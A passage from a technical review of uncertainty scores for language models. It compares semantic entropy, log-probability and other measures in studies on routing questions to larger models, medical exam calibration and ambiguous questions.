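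A model's estimate of its own ability can also be worse than chance. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. On this set, the basic "Yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.396 for Phi-3 and 0.433 for Llama, so the models tended to be more confident about the questions they got wrong. Centring the weights on a middle layer raised these figures to 0.564 and 0.632, but the researchers needed 100 labelled questions to find that layer.

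They also used Internal Confidence to decide when Phi-3 should read web search results before answering TriviaQA questions, and when it should hand a question to Llama. At some thresholds, the system made fewer searches or used the larger model less often without losing accuracy. The label from the main experiment covers only part of these decisions, because it records whether the model would fail without help but not whether the search results or the larger model would correct the failure.

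### Passing a question to a stronger model

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, distinguish three things a score can predict: whether the small model is wrong, whether the small model is wrong and the large one right, and whether the large model is right. Passing the question to the large model would improve the answer only when the second is true.

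They tested several scores on 250 GSM8K problems with the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. For each problem, they drew ten answers from the small model at a temperature of 0.7 and computed the semantic entropy. They took the small model's official answer from the largest group of equivalent answers. The small model's accuracy was 37.2%, and the large model's was 48.4%. From their figures, both models were right on 28.4% of the problems, only the small one on 8.8%, only the large one on 20.0%, and neither on 42.8%.

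The table gives the AUROC of four scores for each target. For the third target, a high score should mean that the large model is wrong.

| Score | Small model wrong | Small model wrong, large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Negative log-probability per token | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| The two combined | 0.852 | 0.749 | 0.608 |
| Number of steps in the reference solution | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

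The ranking changes from column to column. The log-probability and the number of steps do about equally well on the first target, but the log-probability does much better on the second and the number of steps does much better on the third. With three samples per problem instead of ten, entropy was much better than the log-probability at finding the small model's mistakes (0.791 against 0.651) but slightly worse at finding the mistakes that the large model would fix (0.630 against 0.658). The second gap is too small to rely on, because redrawing the samples for one set of questions changed an AUROC by almost 0.04.

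Entropy does worse on the second target because the small model's samples contain little information about the large model. A score that detected every mistake by the small model, but not which ones the large model would fix, would have an AUROC of 0.73 on this target. It would rank the 20.0% of questions that only the large model gets right above the 37.2% that the small model gets right, and tie them with the 42.8% that both get wrong, which gives (0.372 + 0.428/2)/0.8 = 0.73. Entropy did about as well as this score.

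Such a detector would still give the highest possible accuracy, 57.2%, because passing a question on when both models get it wrong doesn't lower accuracy. But it would pass on 62.8% of the problems when 20.0% would be enough. For this pair of models, the choice between the first two targets mostly affects how many problems the detector passes on.

Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%. Sending the same number at random gave 43.5%, and using the large model for everything gave 48.4%. The router can be more accurate than the large model alone because it leaves the small model some of the problems that only the small model gets right.

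Pishehvar and colleagues added several controls, and one overturned a result they had already accepted. On a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. They then ranked the problems by the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a few lines of code can compute from the question alone. This ranking reached 0.839 and 0.830, so ten samples per problem had added nothing measurable to an estimate of difficulty.

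On GSM8K, entropy beat the difficulty estimate by 0.871 to 0.649. Pishehvar and colleagues regard this as a demanding comparison, because counting the steps requires the reference solution, which a router would never have. But the number of steps may be a crude measure of how hard a problem is for the small model. A predictor trained on that model's past successes, such as P(IK), would be a stronger baseline, and they didn't test one on GSM8K.

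Raw difficulty can also look useless for predicting a target that depends on it. For example, a large model helps most on questions of medium difficulty, because the small model gets the easy ones right and both models get the very hard ones wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore also scored each question by how often the target occurred among other questions of similar difficulty. On GSM8K this did no better than raw difficulty, perhaps because the measure was crude.

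Another control is to measure how much a perfect router would improve on the large model alone. The gain would have been only 2.1 percentage points on the arithmetic problems, compared with 8.8 on GSM8K. In a pilot on PopQA, both models got 72% of the questions wrong, and the small model was never right where the large one was wrong. The facts were missing from both models, so looking up documents would probably have helped more than using a larger model.

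Sampling can also cost more than it saves. If one answer from the small model costs 1 unit and one from the large model costs 12, drawing ten samples and sending 56% of questions to the large model costs an average of 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question. Sending every question to the large model costs 12. Entropy found the small model's errors just as well with five samples as with ten (0.865 against 0.862 in the same experiment), and one five-sample setting reached 52.0% accuracy for 11.6 units. That saving over the large model alone is small, and Pishehvar and colleagues estimated the cost ratio from the models' sizes and left out the cost of grouping the answers.

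They also tried a score that needs no samples from the small model and is based on how the models did on similar earlier questions. On GSM8K, it predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.607, but the router used 6.8 units per question. The same method had predicted the large model's success on the arithmetic problems with an AUROC of 0.908, because similar arithmetic problems were almost always equally hard. On GSM8K, this fell to 0.518.

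The main finding held up on a second set of 150 GSM8K problems, where entropy predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.863. The result still covers only one dataset and one pair of models.

### When spread beats the answer's own likelihood

One result in the routing study seems to contradict the argument for using the top answer's probability. Semantic entropy predicted the labelled answer's label far better than log-probability per token did (0.871 against 0.647), even though the log-probability came from an answer in the same group as the labelled one, the largest group.

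Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a similar gap in medicine. They gave ten open models 1,810 four-option exam questions from 11 specialties. The models wrote out an answer and marked the letter of the option they chose, which determined whether the answer counted as correct. G-NLL was the negative log-probability of the greedy answer's full text. For semantic entropy, Testoni and Calixto drew ten answers at a temperature of 0.6, shuffled the options each time and grouped the answers by the option chosen.

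Semantic entropy was the strongest method overall, while G-NLL did poorly for most models. The table gives detailed results for two models that reason before answering, on questions from the six most common specialties. Calibration error is the average gap between a score, read as a probability of being right, and accuracy.

| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | Calibration error, DeepSeek-R1-70B | Calibration error, s1.1-32B |
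|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| G-NLL | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |

When Testoni and Calixto repeated the sampling at a temperature of 1, semantic entropy had an AUROC above 0.8 for seven of the ten models. The lowest was 0.665, for Mistral-7B.

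The gap most likely arises because G-NLL includes a lot of text that has nothing to do with the choice of option. Suppose a model chooses an option with probability 0.95 on one question and 0.50 on another. The negative log-probabilities of the two choices are 0.05 and 0.69. If the model then explains its first choice in 80 tokens and its second in 40, at an average of 0.3 nats per token, the totals are 24.05 and 12.69. G-NLL then ranks the first answer as much more uncertain, only because it is longer. Dividing by length gives 0.30 and 0.31, which barely separates the two answers. Semantic entropy ignores the explanations and counts only the options.

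This fits Aichberger and colleagues' results, in which G-NLL lost much of its advantage when the answers were full sentences. It also means the clinical benchmark doesn't test the argument for using the top answer's probability. For a multiple-choice question, that argument supports using the probability of the chosen option, which G-NLL estimates poorly.

Log-probability is also harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Testoni and Calixto calculated it from the final answer alone because this worked better in early trials. But that probability depends on the line of reasoning the model happened to follow, so the final answer can look certain even if another line would have led firmly to a different option. Drawing ten samples can show whether different lines of reasoning lead to different answers.

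Shuffling the options adds information to semantic entropy. A model that picks the first option whenever it doesn't know the answer would look certain if the order never changed. With shuffling, its choices spread over all four options, and the entropy rises towards ln 4, or 1.39 nats. G-NLL uses a single greedy answer, which is generated from only one order.

Neither study compares spread with the share of the same ten samples that agree with the labelled answer, so neither separates spread from confidence in one answer. If the labelled answer is the most common one, as in the routing study, the two scores will often rank questions in nearly the same order. The evidence favours comparing meanings across several samples over using the likelihood of one text, but it doesn't show that a question-level score is better than an answer-specific one.

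Using the reasoning features in the table is an alternative that takes less computation, since it needs only one answer per question. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the model's reasoning, then fitted a simple regression on 40% of the questions to predict correctness. This method requires correctness labels, and it gave little improvement for s1.1-32B on the less common specialties.

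### Questions with several good answers

So far, each question has had one correct answer, so disagreement among a model's answers has been a sign of error. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, argue that this isn't true of open-ended questions. Their example is "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. One imaginary model gives a different sensible answer every time. Another also varies its answer every time, but some of its answers are nonsense. Both have the highest possible semantic entropy. A third model repeats one nonsensical answer and looks almost certain.

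They propose a score called PROBAR (probability of adequate responses), which is the share of sampled answers that a second model judges acceptable without seeing any reference answers. If the judge accepts nine out of ten answers, the score is 0.9, however much the answers differ. This is still a question-level score, and it estimates the same quantity as the expected accuracy that Lin and colleagues used as a label, but with a judge in place of known answers.

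Ilia and Aziz tested it with four OPT models on questions about a passage, general knowledge questions and next-word prediction. For the two question-answering tasks, they labelled each question by whether the greedy answer was acceptable. PROBAR generally had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, though not for the 13-billion-parameter model on general knowledge. When they grouped and judged the answers to 50 ambiguous questions by hand, PROBAR still did much better, so errors in the automatic grouping don't explain the difference. Labelling a random sample instead of the greedy answer gave similar results.

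Ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation, because PROBAR also did better on unambiguous questions. The judges were Mistral models, released about two years after OPT, and they may just have identified wrong answers that OPT repeated. A fairer comparison would have used the same judge's score for the greedy answer alone, which is an answer-specific score, but Ilia and Aziz don't report one. They also divided semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of groups, which gives a five-to-five split the same uncertainty score as ten different answers and may have weakened the baseline.

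*Why Don't You Know?* separates the causes of disagreement more carefully. Its dataset has 539 groups of three related questions. The first question in each group has one correct answer. The second has several, any of which is accepted, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?" The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B, and measured how well about 20 scores predicted whether the model's response was right.

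No method was best throughout. All the scores correlated most strongly with correctness on questions with one answer, where methods that combine agreement with token probabilities did best. When several answers were valid, scores based on token probabilities sometimes did better than those based on agreement. For ambiguous questions, asking the model to state its confidence worked well, especially with the larger models.

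When a question has several valid answers, the scores become misleading, although both kinds of target are unaffected. Suppose a model has to name a desert animal and answers "camel" four times, "scorpion" three times and "fennec fox" three times. Every answer is right, so the expected accuracy is 1. Yet the semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, higher than the 0.90 for the Australian question, where four answers in ten were wrong. The answer-specific score is misleading too, because the share of samples that agree with "camel" is only 0.4. Likelihood has the same problem. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, each has a negative log-probability of ln N, which is 1.61 nats for five answers.

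Switching from a question-level score to an answer-specific one therefore doesn't solve this problem. The score has to estimate whether answers are right without treating them as mutually exclusive. P(IK) and PROBAR can do this for a question, and P(True) can do it for an answer.

Ambiguity is more serious because it affects the labels. Nobody can tell whether "1979" is right without knowing which building the user meant, so both expected accuracy and the correctness of one answer depend on how the researchers treat the missing information. Ilia and Aziz accept an answer that fits any reasonable reading of the question, whereas *Why Don't You Know?* counts any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong and only a request for clarification or a refusal as right.

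The models in the second test nearly always answered ambiguous questions directly, so nearly all of these responses were labelled wrong. The researchers mixed them with responses to questions that had a single answer, and a score did well largely by telling the two kinds of question apart. That is a reasonable test of when to ask the user for clarification, because that decision is about the question. But the spread of a model's answers is an unreliable guide to when to ask, because a model may settle on one reading and repeat the same answer every time.

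### Matching the score to the decision

The table lists the type of score and the label that suit each decision. If a label depends on how much a second model or a set of documents would help, evaluators have to run the system both with and without that help.

| Decision | Type of score | Label for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to let the model answer, if it will return its greedy answer | U(x) | Whether the greedy answer is right |
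| Whether to let the model answer, if it will sample its reply | U(x) | Expected accuracy |
| Whether to retrieve documents | U(x) | Whether the model is wrong without the documents and right with them |
| Whether to use a stronger model, before the small one answers | U(x) | Whether the small model is wrong and the large one right |
| Whether to use a stronger model, after the small one answers | C(x, y), possibly with U(x) | Whether this answer is wrong and the large model's is right |
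| Whether to ask the user for clarification | U(x) | Whether people judge that the question lacks essential information |
| Whether to show or withhold an answer | C(x, y) | Whether that answer is right |
| Which of several answers to return | C(x, y) | Which answers to the same question are right, measured by within-question AUROC |
| Which claims in a long text to check | C(x, y) for each claim | Whether each claim is true |
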